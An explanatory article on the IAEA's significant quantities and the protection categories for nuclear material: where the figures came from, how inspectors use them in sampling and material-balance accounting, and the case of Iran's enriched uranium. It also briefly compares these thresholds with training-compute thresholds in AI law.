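# Significant quantities and protection categories for nuclear material, and their use as a model for tiered duties on AI developers

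## What are nuclear material thresholds for?

Nuclear material thresholds are set amounts of plutonium or uranium at which the duties of the holder or an inspector increase. The two main sets are used for inspections and for security. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear industry to catch governments that turn civil material to weapons. It plans these inspections around "significant quantities", which are 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Governments guard the same materials against theft, and they decide how heavily by sorting them into Categories I, II and III. Category I, the strictest, starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235. Some recent laws on artificial intelligence similarly impose duties that start at a set amount of computing, so the nuclear thresholds now also interest people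 concerned with AI regulation.

### Plutonium, uranium and enrichment

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in their number of neutrons. About 99.3 percent is uranium-238 and only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235. Uranium-235 is the useful isotope because neutrons of any energy can split its nucleus, which lets a chain reaction run. Enrichment means both the share of uranium-235 in a lot of uranium and the industrial process that raises that share. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines highly enriched uranium (HEU) as uranium containing at least 20 percent uranium-235 by weight. Low enriched uranium, which falls between the natural level and 20 percent, is the ordinary fuel of power reactors, usually at 3 to 5 percent.

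The 25-kilogram figure refers only to the uranium-235 in the material. It takes 125 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent to contain that much, or about 28 kilograms enriched to 90 percent.

Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. It forms in reactors when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the spent fuel, mixed with highly radioactive waste products, until a reprocessing plant separates it. A third material, uranium-233, is made from thorium in a reactor and is much rarer. The IAEA classes plutonium, uranium-233 and HEU as direct-use material because they can be used in a weapon without further enrichment or more time in a reactor. Plutonium that is 80 percent or more plutonium-238 is excluded. Natural, depleted and low enriched uranium and thorium are indirect-use material, and their significant quantities are far larger, such as 75 kilograms of uranium-235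 in low enriched uranium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

Direct-use material comes only from an enrichment plant, or from a reactor with a reprocessing plant. These are large, costly and conspicuous, and few countries have mastered them, which is why people usually regard access to the material as the main obstacle to making a nuclear weapon. The IAEA plans on the same premise. Its Safeguards Criteria, the inspection rules its staff developed between 1988 and 1995, assume that a state may already have the means to turn diverted material into a usable form. Its estimates of how long that step would take also assume that the necessary facilities exist and the non-nuclear parts are ready. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic and do not describe any particular country, but they leave the material as the one thing for inspectors to watch.

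The premise fits governments better than it fits criminals. A state with a nuclear industry has laboratories, engineers and time, while a gang with stolen material would still face most of the other obstacles. Material is also easier to control than expertise, because people can weigh it, seal it and check it against a ledger.

### The agency, the treaty and the standard agreement

The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. Its Statute came into force on 29 July 1957 and gave it two tasks that are in tension: to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy, and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help does not serve a military purpose. The second task led to safeguards, the accounting and inspection that the IAEA uses to verify that civil material stays in civil use. Under the Statute alone, safeguards applied only to projects that the IAEA assisted and activities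 that states chose to submit.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 5 March 1970, made the duty general. Five parties count as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, agrees to accept IAEA safeguards on its peaceful nuclear activities. In exchange, the treaty recognises a right to civil nuclear energy and commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA also applied safeguards in 2024 to specified items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and to selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states.

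Each non-nuclear-weapon state settles the details in an agreement with the IAEA. Nearly all of these agreements follow one template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153. A state that signs accepts safeguards on all the "source or special fissionable material" (uranium, thorium and plutonium) in its peaceful activities. Coverage has no minimum quantity, apart from narrow exemptions such as gram quantities inside instruments, and it excludes mining and ore processing. The significant quantity therefore affects how closely the IAEA inspects a state that is already covered, and has little to do with which states are covered.

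The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them, partly with its own measurements. At the negotiating governments' wish, the template also requires inspectors to avoid hampering a country's economic development and limits the IAEA to requesting the minimum information it needs. Under Paragraph 6, the agency should concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle with material from which weapons "could readily be made".

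The numerical thresholds rest on paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153. It sets the objective of safeguards as "timely detection" when a state diverts "significant quantities" of its civil material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. "Significant" sets a minimum amount that inspectors are expected to detect, and "timely" limits how long detection may take. A minimum is necessary because a plant that handles uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid cannot account for every gram. Some material clings to pipes and filters, and every instrument has an error. INFCIRC/153 accepts this, and requires the IAEA's technical conclusion for each accounting area to state the amount of material unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy. No inspector could meet an objective of detecting any loss whatever.

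INFCIRC/153 does not specify how much nuclear material is significant, and its list of definitions has no entry for "significant quantity". The numbers came from the IAEA's technical work and appeared in the first edition of its glossary by 1980. The current edition opens with a notice that it has no legal status and is not a basis for settling disputes over safeguards agreements. These widely quoted figures are therefore planning figures for an inspectorate, and no treaty sets them.

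The glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", allowing for unavoidable losses in the process. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, a short commentary for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Moore (2025) complains that writers often misstate this as the amount in one bomb, or the least that a bomb could need. Both are wrong, and the second is the more serious mistake because it suggests that anything below 8 or 25 kilograms is harmless. The definition doesn't support that inference, since it doesn't address smaller amounts.

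### Diversion and theft

Nuclear material can leave peaceful use through diversion, when a government takes its own, or through theft. According to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022), "diversion" has no special technical meaning. The center understands it as using material that is under a peaceful-use commitment for a purpose the agreement prohibits, which for NPT parties means making nuclear explosives. The IAEA's definition, echoing paragraph 28, also includes removal "for purposes unknown". This matters in practice because an accountant can show that material is missing long before anybody can show what it was for. The IAEA does not have to find a weapon, or even a weapons programme, before it reports a problem.

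In a case of diversion, the suspect is the government, which also licenses the plant, employs or supervises the guards, and keeps the material accounts. Better fences would not stop it, so the remedy has to come from outside, through independent measurements, seals, cameras, and foreign inspectors with a legal right of entry.

In a theft, by contrast, the government is both the victim and the protector, since it has every reason to keep the material and the police powers to do so. The thieves may be armed outsiders, but past cases more often involve insiders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, argues in *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) that insiders had a part in nearly every documented theft or sabotage whose details are known. Employees have authorised access, know the weak points and can wait for an opportunity. In 2014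 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium, and investigators never identified the culprit.

Guards, barriers, access controls and staff checks protect nuclear material from theft. This physical protection is chiefly the duty of the state and the plant's operator, and the IAEA's role is to advise. The IAEA's main text is *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), the fifth revision of INFCIRC/225, which contains the current table of Categories I to III. Its recommendations are not binding by themselves. However, the Australian government paper *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* explains that some bilateral supply agreements make them legally binding between the two countries by naming INFCIRC/225 as the standard for the material supplied.

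The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a treaty in force since 1987, also sets protection duties. At first these covered material in international transport. In 2005 states agreed to an amendment that extended them to material in domestic use and storage and added a duty to protect facilities against sabotage, but it took effect only in 2016.

Outside scrutiny is correspondingly weaker for physical protection than under safeguards. The IAEA has run more than a hundred advisory missions on physical protection since 1996, but only at the invitation of governments. Its safeguards inspectors do have a right of entry, but for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that material has not gone to weapons, and they have no mandate to assess physical protection. Governments are now revising INFCIRC/225 for the first time in more than a decade, and NTI wants the new text to recommend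 formal programmes against insider threats.

The two systems overlap. Good accounting can expose a thief as well as a dishonest government, and the phrase "purposes unknown" is broad enough that an inspector who finds a shortage need not decide at once whether a thief or the government is to blame. But the systems have different legal texts, authorities and thresholds.

### Two sets of figures

| Material | Significant quantity (IAEA inspections) | Start of Category I (protection against theft) |
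|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 2 kg |
| Uranium-235 in HEU | 25 kg | 5 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | 2 kg |

The Category I figures are for "unirradiated" material, which includes material from a reactor if its radiation is weak enough, such as plutonium separated from spent fuel. Smaller amounts and less enriched uranium go into Categories II and III.

The left-hand column gives the loss that the IAEA designs its inspections to catch, and the right-hand column gives the amount at which a holder has a duty to provide the heaviest protection. The left-hand figures are four or five times higher, but neither column estimates how much material a bomb takes. A store with 3 kilograms of separated plutonium belongs in Category I, with the strictest guarding the recommendations describe, but if a government diverted all of it, the loss would be less than half of one significant quantity.

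The threshold for protection can reasonably be lower than the one for inspections. Stronger doors and more guards at a store cost money, but they work equally well whether the store holds 2 kilograms or 8. Smaller losses are harder for inspectors to detect, because measurement error can hide them in a large plant, and more frequent inspections would have to come out of an agency's limited budget. A thief might also rob more than one site, so the amount in a single store is a poor guide to how much the thief could collect. These reasons show that the difference between the thresholds is not in itself a mistake, but not that 8 and 25 kilograms are the right figures for inspections.

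People who write rules for AI have taken an interest in such figures because some AI laws already set duties by quantity. A developer makes an AI model by training it, a process in which computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large body of examples. The model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, and a California law of 2025 sets a threshold at 10^26. Compute thresholds appeal for much the same reasons as thresholds in kilograms. An official can check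 the count before anything has gone wrong, and the count stands in for a danger that is harder to measure. But a thief would want the plutonium itself, while the arithmetic is finished by the time a model exists and only the model can be stolen or misused.

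## Where do 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 come from?

Both figures are older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states began to sign in July 1968, and the template for safeguards agreements, which followed in 1972. In a booklet from the early 1980s, the IAEA credited the figures to a United Nations report of 6 October 1967 on the effects of nuclear weapons.

### From a cost estimate to an inspection figure

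The consultants who wrote the 1967 report also estimated what it would cost a country to acquire nuclear weapons. To price a warhead, they used amounts of material from a Swedish study made for the purpose, about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium. These were round figures for weapons-grade material, meaning plutonium that is about 95 percent plutonium-239 and uranium enriched to 90 percent or more. The consultants left uranium-233 out of the estimate because they knew of no weapon that had used it, so the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms for uranium-233 probably has some other basis.

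The IAEA called these figures "threshold amounts", which a 1980 article in its *Bulletin* defined as the approximate quantities of material needed for one nuclear explosive device. They were estimates about weapons and did not yet define what inspectors should look for.

In the 1970s the agency came to need a figure for inspectors, as leading industrial countries ratified the treaty and brought their large fuel cycles under inspection. From 1977 the Secretariat, the agency's staff, also had to summarise its inspection results for the Board of Governors, the member states that oversee it. The staff could not tell the Board whether inspections had achieved "timely detection" of "significant quantities" until somebody decided how much material was significant and how quick detection had to be. To help with these criteria, the IAEA appointed a panel of outside consultants, the Standing Advisory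 Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI).

According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, SAGSI spent several years on the problem and concluded that the safeguards objective needed numbers for four terms: the quantity of material, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detecting a diversion and the probability of a false alarm. It sent its estimates to the IAEA's Director of Safeguards in 1977. Cochran, a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental organisation, is one of the main critics of the figures.

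Accounts differ on how much of this was SAGSI's own work. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, state that SAGSI recommended the values. The IAEA wrote in 1980 that SAGSI had "confirmed on a preliminary basis" the values that the Secretariat already used. Both can be true if the Secretariat first took the figures from the United Nations report and SAGSI then checked and endorsed them rather than working out its own.

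SAGSI described its values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such. The IAEA explained in its booklet that such parameters "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and that policy had a part in choosing them. It intended to use them until somebody developed better ones.

The IAEA's published values for a significant quantity have not changed since the first edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* in 1980. The agency revised the glossary in 1987, 2001 and 2022. The values that Cochran and Paine list as current in 1995, when the 1987 edition was in use, match those of 1980, and the 2001 and 2022 editions give the same values and definition. By 2022 the agency had changed much else. It had moved from planning inspections plant by plant to planning them for each state as a whole, and in the foreword to the 2022 edition it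 mentions "numerous technological advancements" since 2001. The provisional values of 1977 are now almost fifty years old, and the estimate behind them is almost sixty.

### A first device, plus losses

The IAEA based the significant quantity (SQ) on how much material a country would need to build its first nuclear weapon. In 1992 Thomas Shea, then at the agency, wrote that the SQ relates to a non-nuclear-weapon state's possible acquisition of "a first nuclear explosive". Cochran and Paine quote the remark in order to dispute the figures. The focus on a first weapon fits the treaty, because the step from none to one matters most for a state that has promised to have no nuclear weapons.

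It then added an allowance for losses. Processing and shaping the material leaves some of it as scrap and residue, so a state would have to take more from its civil stock than it meant to end up with. The allowance belongs in the figure because inspectors check the civil stock, where the whole removal would show.

The IAEA also warns against confusing the SQ with a critical mass, the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction under given conditions. Critical mass is lower and is determined by physics, whereas the SQ depends on assumptions about who is diverting the material and how skilled they are. In a footnote to its booklet, the IAEA acknowledged that nuclear-weapon states had techniques that reduced the amount, but set these aside as "special cases". Critics mainly dispute the assumption about skill, and consider the figures far too high for a technically advanced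 country.

In a second footnote in the same booklet, quoted much less often, the IAEA observed that the politically significant quantity varies by country. One missing SQ might cause considerable alarm in one non-nuclear-weapon state and much less in another, and it would have hardly any political or military meaning in a nuclear-weapon state. The agency nevertheless uses one figure for every country. A uniform figure is easier to defend to member states, who would object to an inspectorate that officially rated some of them more dangerous than others, but it leaves out information that the agency admitted was relevant.

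### The table and its counting rules

The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists a significant quantity (SQ) for each kind of nuclear material. This is the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA uses these values to set the quantity part of its inspection goal.

| Material | One significant quantity | What the IAEA counts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg | All the plutonium |
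| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | The uranium-233 |
| HEU (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg | The uranium-235 |
| Low enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg | The uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | All the uranium |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes | All the uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | All the thorium |

The figures for natural and depleted uranium are rounded equivalents of the 75 kilograms of uranium-235 above them. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about 70 kilograms of uranium-235. Depleted uranium is what remains after enrichment has removed part of the uranium-235. Twenty tonnes of it would contain 75 kilograms of uranium-235 at an enrichment of 0.375 percent, but much depleted uranium is below that level.

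The IAEA counts plutonium by the total weight of the element. Plutonium in spent fuel from a power station contains much less plutonium-239 than the 1967 estimate assumed, but each kilogram still counts the same. The agency thus kept the weight of the threshold amount and dropped the condition about composition, so inspectors don't have to argue with an operator over the quality of a particular batch.

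The one exception is plutonium rich in plutonium-238, which gives off a lot of heat as it decays. Engineers use it in small generators that turn the heat into electricity. States can also ask the IAEA to exempt such plutonium from safeguards.

The agency also widened the original estimate for enriched uranium, which covered enrichment of 90 to 95 percent, to include everything from 20 percent upwards. Its publications are inconsistent about whether the threshold amount of 25 kilograms referred to uranium or uranium-235. The two differ by less than 3 kilograms at the original enrichment but by 100 kilograms at 20 percent, so the rule of counting only the uranium-235 has to be explicit. The table in Moore's 2025 commentary has a misprint in both enriched-uranium rows, which list uranium-233 where the glossary has uranium-235.

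### From uranium-235 to uranium

The mass of uranium that contains one SQ is the SQ divided by the enrichment. At 60 percent enrichment, that is 25 kilograms divided by 0.60, or 41.7 kilograms.

| Enrichment | Uranium-235 in one SQ | Uranium that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 kg | 27.8 kg |
| 60% | 25 kg | 41.7 kg |
| 20% | 25 kg | 125 kg |
| Just under 20% | 75 kg | 375 kg |
| 5% | 75 kg | 1,500 kg |

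Within each class, the number of SQs in a given mass of uranium rises smoothly with enrichment, but at 20 percent it triples. A store of 375 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.9 percent holds about one SQ, while the same mass at 20 percent holds three, although the material is almost identical. The SQ is larger below 20 percent, at 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because that uranium would need further enrichment. But the same 75 kilograms applies to ordinary power-reactor fuel at 5 percent and to uranium just short of 20 percent, which is much closer to HEU.

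Any threshold on a continuous scale produces such a jump, which does little harm where few people hold material near the line. The 20 percent line matters more now because some new reactor designs use fuel enriched to only slightly below it, called high-assay low-enriched uranium. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, wrote about this fuel's proliferation risks in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2025, and that article prompted Moore's commentary a month later.

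### A minimum, a bomb's worth or a planning figure

Lyman wrote in parentheses that the SQ is commonly understood as the approximate amount of material for one bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Moore disputes this explanation but otherwise praises the article, and supposes that Lyman was simplifying.

The idea that the SQ is the minimum needed for a bomb has the least support, and Moore also rejects it. Cochran and Paine wrote in 1995 that the SQ "is said to represent the minimum amount" that a diverter could use directly, then argued that the true minimum was much lower. But the IAEA had included an allowance for losses and conceded that some states could manage with less, so it can hardly have meant the figure as a minimum. Moore also points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.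 The two figures could not both be the physical minimum, but both can be reasonable for planning against different adversaries. Cochran and Paine's objection still matters, because a figure that was never meant as a minimum may still be too high for its purpose.

The IAEA's threshold amounts were estimates of the material needed for one device, and the agency deliberately set the SQs for plutonium, uranium-233 and HEU to the same weights. Lyman's description of an SQ as a bomb's worth is therefore a fair account of where those figures came from. It fits today's SQs less well, because the agency has extended the term to materials and mixtures that the original estimate did not cover, such as thorium, for which one SQ is 20 tonnes.

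The remaining interpretation is that the SQ is a planning figure, which is how the IAEA uses it and how Moore reads it. The agency combines the quantity with a time limit to determine what kinds of inspection a plant needs and how often. This interpretation makes better sense of the definition's wording. If inspectors cannot exclude a nuclear explosive at 8 kilograms of plutonium, they cannot exclude one at 9 or 20 either, so the definition alone could not produce the number 8. The number also depends on the assumptions about a first device and losses, and on a judgement about what an inspectorate can reasonably undertake.

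Calling the SQ a planning figure explains what the number means, but it does not show that the plan is a good one, and Moore does not use this reading to excuse the figures. If a state could divert enough material for a weapon while staying below the SQ, Moore argues, there is "an arguable 'hole' in the system" that governments should recognise, keep under review and close if the risk becomes too great.

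### Iran's 60 percent uranium

The distinction matters when a news report converts a stockpile into a number of bombs, and Iran is the best-known recent case. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That stock contained 264.5 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 SQs of 25 kilograms each. The same weight of uranium at 5 percent would contain 22 kilograms of uranium-235, or 0.3 of an SQ, because the SQ for uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The enrichment therefore accounts for nearly all of the concern.

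A result like this compares the stock with the loss that the IAEA plans to detect. One SQ of this material is 41.7 kilograms of uranium, a little under a tenth of the stock, so inspectors would need to notice if a tenth of it went missing. People often describe such a result as "enough for ten bombs", but the calculation does not give a number of weapons, which would depend on what Iran did with the material and how well.

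The 440.9-kilogram figure is also old. The IAEA's report of 1 September 2026 still gave that estimate with its original date and said the agency could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). A further confidential report, sent to member states on 13 November, said the agency had been unable to verify the stock since June 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening further attacks, and that it remained committed to resuming safeguards once conditions allowed.

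Inspectors have not returned to any of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* notes that some of Iran's nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA has also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

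Since June 2025 the IAEA has inspected only one Iranian facility, the Bushehr power station. Its Russian fuel is enriched to 4.5 percent, at which one SQ is 1,667 kilograms of uranium. The agency has no current measurement of the 60 percent stock, for which one SQ is 41.7 kilograms. The figure of 10.6 SQs therefore describes what Iran held in June 2025, and the IAEA cannot say how much of that material is still where it was.

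## How do inspectors use a significant quantity?

A significant quantity (SQ) is the size of loss that inspectors should notice. A country can hold hundreds of SQs under safeguards and fully comply with the rules. The IAEA uses the SQ to decide how many containers inspectors check and how often they visit. Under its Safeguards Criteria, each plant has an inspection goal with a quantity component and a timeliness component.

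To meet the quantity component, inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody diverted one SQ or more over a "material balance period", usually a year, and that the plant did not secretly produce or separate direct-use material. To meet the timeliness component, they must inspect often enough to rule out an "abrupt" diversion, the removal of a whole SQ in a short time.

### From a quantity to a schedule

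Inspectors must return more often for material that a state could turn into finished metal parts more quickly. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives the agency's estimates of these conversion times and the goals it derived from them.

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use (separated plutonium, fresh HEU) | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks in other forms | One month |
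| Irradiated direct-use (plutonium or HEU in spent fuel) | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Indirect-use (low enriched or natural uranium) | 3 to 12 months | One year |

Inspectors generally check a store of separated plutonium every month, a pond of spent fuel every quarter and a stock of low enriched uranium once a year. The goal and the estimate match least closely in the first row. A month is three or four times the estimated conversion time for metal, so inspectors could meet their goal and still learn of a loss too late. But the estimates assume that a state has everything else ready, and few do, so in most cases inspectors have some extra time.

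The agency uses longer intervals in a country where it has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear activities. The 2022 glossary still ties inspection frequency to timeliness goals, but its chapter on safeguards concepts no longer lists the three periods.

The SQ also determines how much work an inspector does on arrival. Nobody measures every container in a large store, so the IAEA calculates a sample size:

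n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, β is the risk the agency is willing to take of missing the loss, and D is the number of containers whose contents add up to one SQ. Suppose a store has 100 identical cans, each containing 2 kilograms of plutonium, so that four cans make up one SQ. To have a 90 percent chance of sampling at least one of the four, inspectors have to check 44 cans. A 50 percent chance takes 16 cans and a 20 percent chance takes 6. With an SQ of 4 kilograms, the 90 percent sample would rise to 69 cans, which is partly why a lower SQ would cost money.

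The formula assumes that a measurement always exposes a faulty can. Real instruments can miss one, so inspectors divide the sample between quick checks and slower, more precise ones. The agency calls a detection probability of 90 percent high, 50 percent medium and 20 percent low.

Inspectors can also make the opposite mistake and report a loss where there was none. The 2001 glossary puts the probability of a false alarm when no material is missing at 5 percent or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1 percent as an example. A false alarm casts suspicion on a government the agency works with, and somebody has to investigate it. But with the same instruments, inspectors can only reduce false alarms by missing more real losses.

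Lyman (2005) argued in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that the agency should accept more false alarms where plutonium is at stake, since people put up with them at airport security. If anything, the agency has since become less willing to accept them.

The agency also treats an inconsistency in the records as a possible "anomaly" if it involves one SQ or more. Under the 2001 definition, the agency fully attained its inspection goal for a plant only if staff resolved all such anomalies in time.

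### The material balance

Some plants, including most reactors, keep all their material in separate, identifiable pieces. At a reactor, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies and read their identification numbers. The count should match the books exactly, and any difference points to a problem such as a clerical mistake.

Plants that handle powder, liquid or gas have to rely on measurement. Once a year, typically, the operator stops, cleans out the equipment as far as possible and measures what is there. The amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) follows from a simple sum:

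MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms, takes in 3,000, sends out 2,900 and finds 595 at the end has a MUF of 5 kilograms. A negative MUF is an apparent gain. "Receipts" includes anything the plant itself produced, and "shipments" includes waste that has left the account.

Each of the four terms has a measurement error, so a MUF of exactly zero would be a coincidence in such a plant. Statisticians combine these errors into the standard deviation of the MUF, written σ. If no material is missing, the calculated MUF will fall within 2σ of zero about 95 percent of the time. The inspector has to judge whether a MUF is too large for measurement error to explain.

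The smallest loss that such a test can reliably detect is a multiple of σ. If the agency raises an alarm whenever the MUF exceeds 1.645σ, honest plants will set it off 5 percent of the time. A real loss raises the expected MUF by the amount lost. For the MUF to exceed the alarm threshold 95 percent of the time, the loss must be 1.645σ above the threshold, or 3.29σ in total. With a stricter false alarm rate of 1 percent and a detection probability of 90 percent, the multiple is about 3.6.

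### A large reprocessing plant

Reprocessing plants are the hardest case. About 1 percent of spent fuel is plutonium, so a plant that handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year processes about 8 tonnes of plutonium, or 1,000 SQs. The IAEA's expected error for the balance of a plutonium reprocessing plant is 1 percent, which here is 80 kilograms, or 10 SQs. Multiplying by 3.29 gives 263 kilograms, so an annual balance alone would reliably reveal only a loss of about 33 SQs or more. A loss of one SQ would barely affect the result.

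Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published essentially this calculation in 1990. According to Lyman, Miller arrived at 246 kilograms for the 800-tonne plant at Rokkasho in Japan. The agency knew of the difficulty and for a time used a second, looser standard, the accountancy verification goal, which applied the same factor of 3.29 to express how much measurement at a given plant could actually detect. The term had disappeared from the Safeguards Criteria by 1991, but dropping the goal did not reduce the measurement error. Lyman allows that some people saw the change as a tightening of standards, but he suspects that it hid an embarrassing number.

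The 1 percent figure is also open to some doubt. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) explains that the agency set the errors for whole material balances in the 1970s, based on what operators could achieve at the time, and has never revised them. The other values range from 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment plants to 25 percent for separate stores of waste.

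Since 1993 the agency has also published target values for single measurements, which it revises as instruments improve. Its analysts derive them from decades of paired results, in which an operator and an inspector measured the same item, and outside experts review them. Each target is meant to be achievable in an ordinary plant laboratory and is not a legal requirement. Inspectors use the targets to check whether a particular scale or laboratory method is performing as it should, but the targets do not provide a new overall error for a plant.

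A modern plant may well have an error below 1 percent. With half the error, the annual balance would reliably reveal a loss of about 130 kilograms, still more than 16 SQs. To detect the loss of a single SQ as reliably, the operator would need an error of about 0.03 percent on the whole balance, some thirty times smaller than the standard. Taking more measurements would not be enough, because repetition averages out random errors but not the constant error from a miscalibrated tank.

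### Seals, cameras and faster accounts

The agency has always used other measures alongside the annual balance. INFCIRC/153, the template for safeguards agreements, makes accountancy the measure "of fundamental importance" and names containment and surveillance, mainly seals and cameras, as important complements. It also permits continuous inspection of plants with large amounts of plutonium or HEU. These measures help because, even when measurement error is large, someone would still have to get material unseen out of a heavily shielded building that inspectors and their instruments monitor.

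Near-real-time accountancy shortens the interval between balances. The operator keeps running records of every item and of the material inside the equipment, and shares them with the agency almost as soon as they change. If the 800-tonne plant could close a balance every week, about 160 kilograms of plutonium would pass through it in each period. An error of 1 percent would be 1.6 kilograms, and the test would reliably detect an abrupt loss of a little over 5 kilograms, less than one SQ. Miller reached the same conclusion about weekly balances.

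A full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so nobody can do one weekly. The frequent balances have to use estimates of how much material is inside running equipment, and their value depends on how good those estimates are. They are also much less useful for detecting small losses over a long period than for detecting a sudden loss.

Lyman collected cases in which accounts went wrong at working plants:

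- At a Japanese plant in Tokai that made plutonium fuel, the MUF had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994, as powder stuck to the equipment. The operator resisted the agency's request to cut the equipment open until the discrepancy became public. It then spent 100 million dollars on cleaning and replacement, and by November 1996 reported a MUF of less than 10 kilograms.
- At the Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan acknowledged in 2003 a cumulative gap of 206 kilograms between the plutonium estimated to be in the fuel that arrived and the plutonium measured. A few months later it put the unexplained part at 59 kilograms and attributed the rest to waste, fuel cladding and radioactive decay.
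- At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, or nearly 24 SQs. The first sign came from the accounting staff, eight months after the leak began.

None of these was a diversion, and at Thorp the accountants noticed the loss before the safety instruments detected it, which counts in favour of accountancy. But detection took eight months, against a goal of one month, even though the operator had described near-real-time accounting there as "fully operational" in 2001. The Tokai fuel plant had a different problem that better instruments would not have fixed. The agency knew about the discrepancy but could not get it resolved for years.

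The assurance that cameras and seals add is harder to judge, because nobody can quantify it. According to the IAEA's 2001 glossary, the agency can quantify the detection probability for accountancy, but the glossary gives no equivalent figure for surveillance. Lyman also quotes the team that designed the safeguards at Rokkasho, who attribute their success above all to full cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator. This offers limited reassurance, because safeguards have to work on governments that do not cooperate. In 2005 Lyman had found no report claiming that the agency could meet its detection goals at the plant. At plants of this size, then, accountancy alone cannot meet the SQ target, and the case for having met it depends partly on judgement.

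### Duties that grow with the amount

Inspectors use the SQ to decide what to look for, but INFCIRC/153 uses a different unit, the effective kilogram, to set how much inspection a plant should accept. For plutonium, this is the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a kilogram at 90 percent counts for 0.81 and a kilogram at 5 percent for 0.0025. A kilogram of natural uranium counts for 0.0001, and a kilogram of thorium or the most depleted uranium for half of that.

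| Material | Mass in one effective kilogram | Mass in one SQ |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium at 90% | 1.2 kg | 27.8 kg |
| Uranium at 20% | 25 kg | 125 kg |
| Uranium at 5% | 400 kg | 1,500 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |

Squaring the enrichment avoids the SQ's jump at 20 percent. Raising the enrichment of a 375-kilogram stock from 19.9 to 20 percent increases its effective kilograms only from 14.9 to 15.

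Several duties depend on the effective kilogram. A place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram is a "facility" and requires the full set of design reports, while one that uses less is a "location outside facilities" and has lighter reporting requirements. A plant with no more than 5 effective kilograms in stock or annual throughput gets at most one routine inspection a year.

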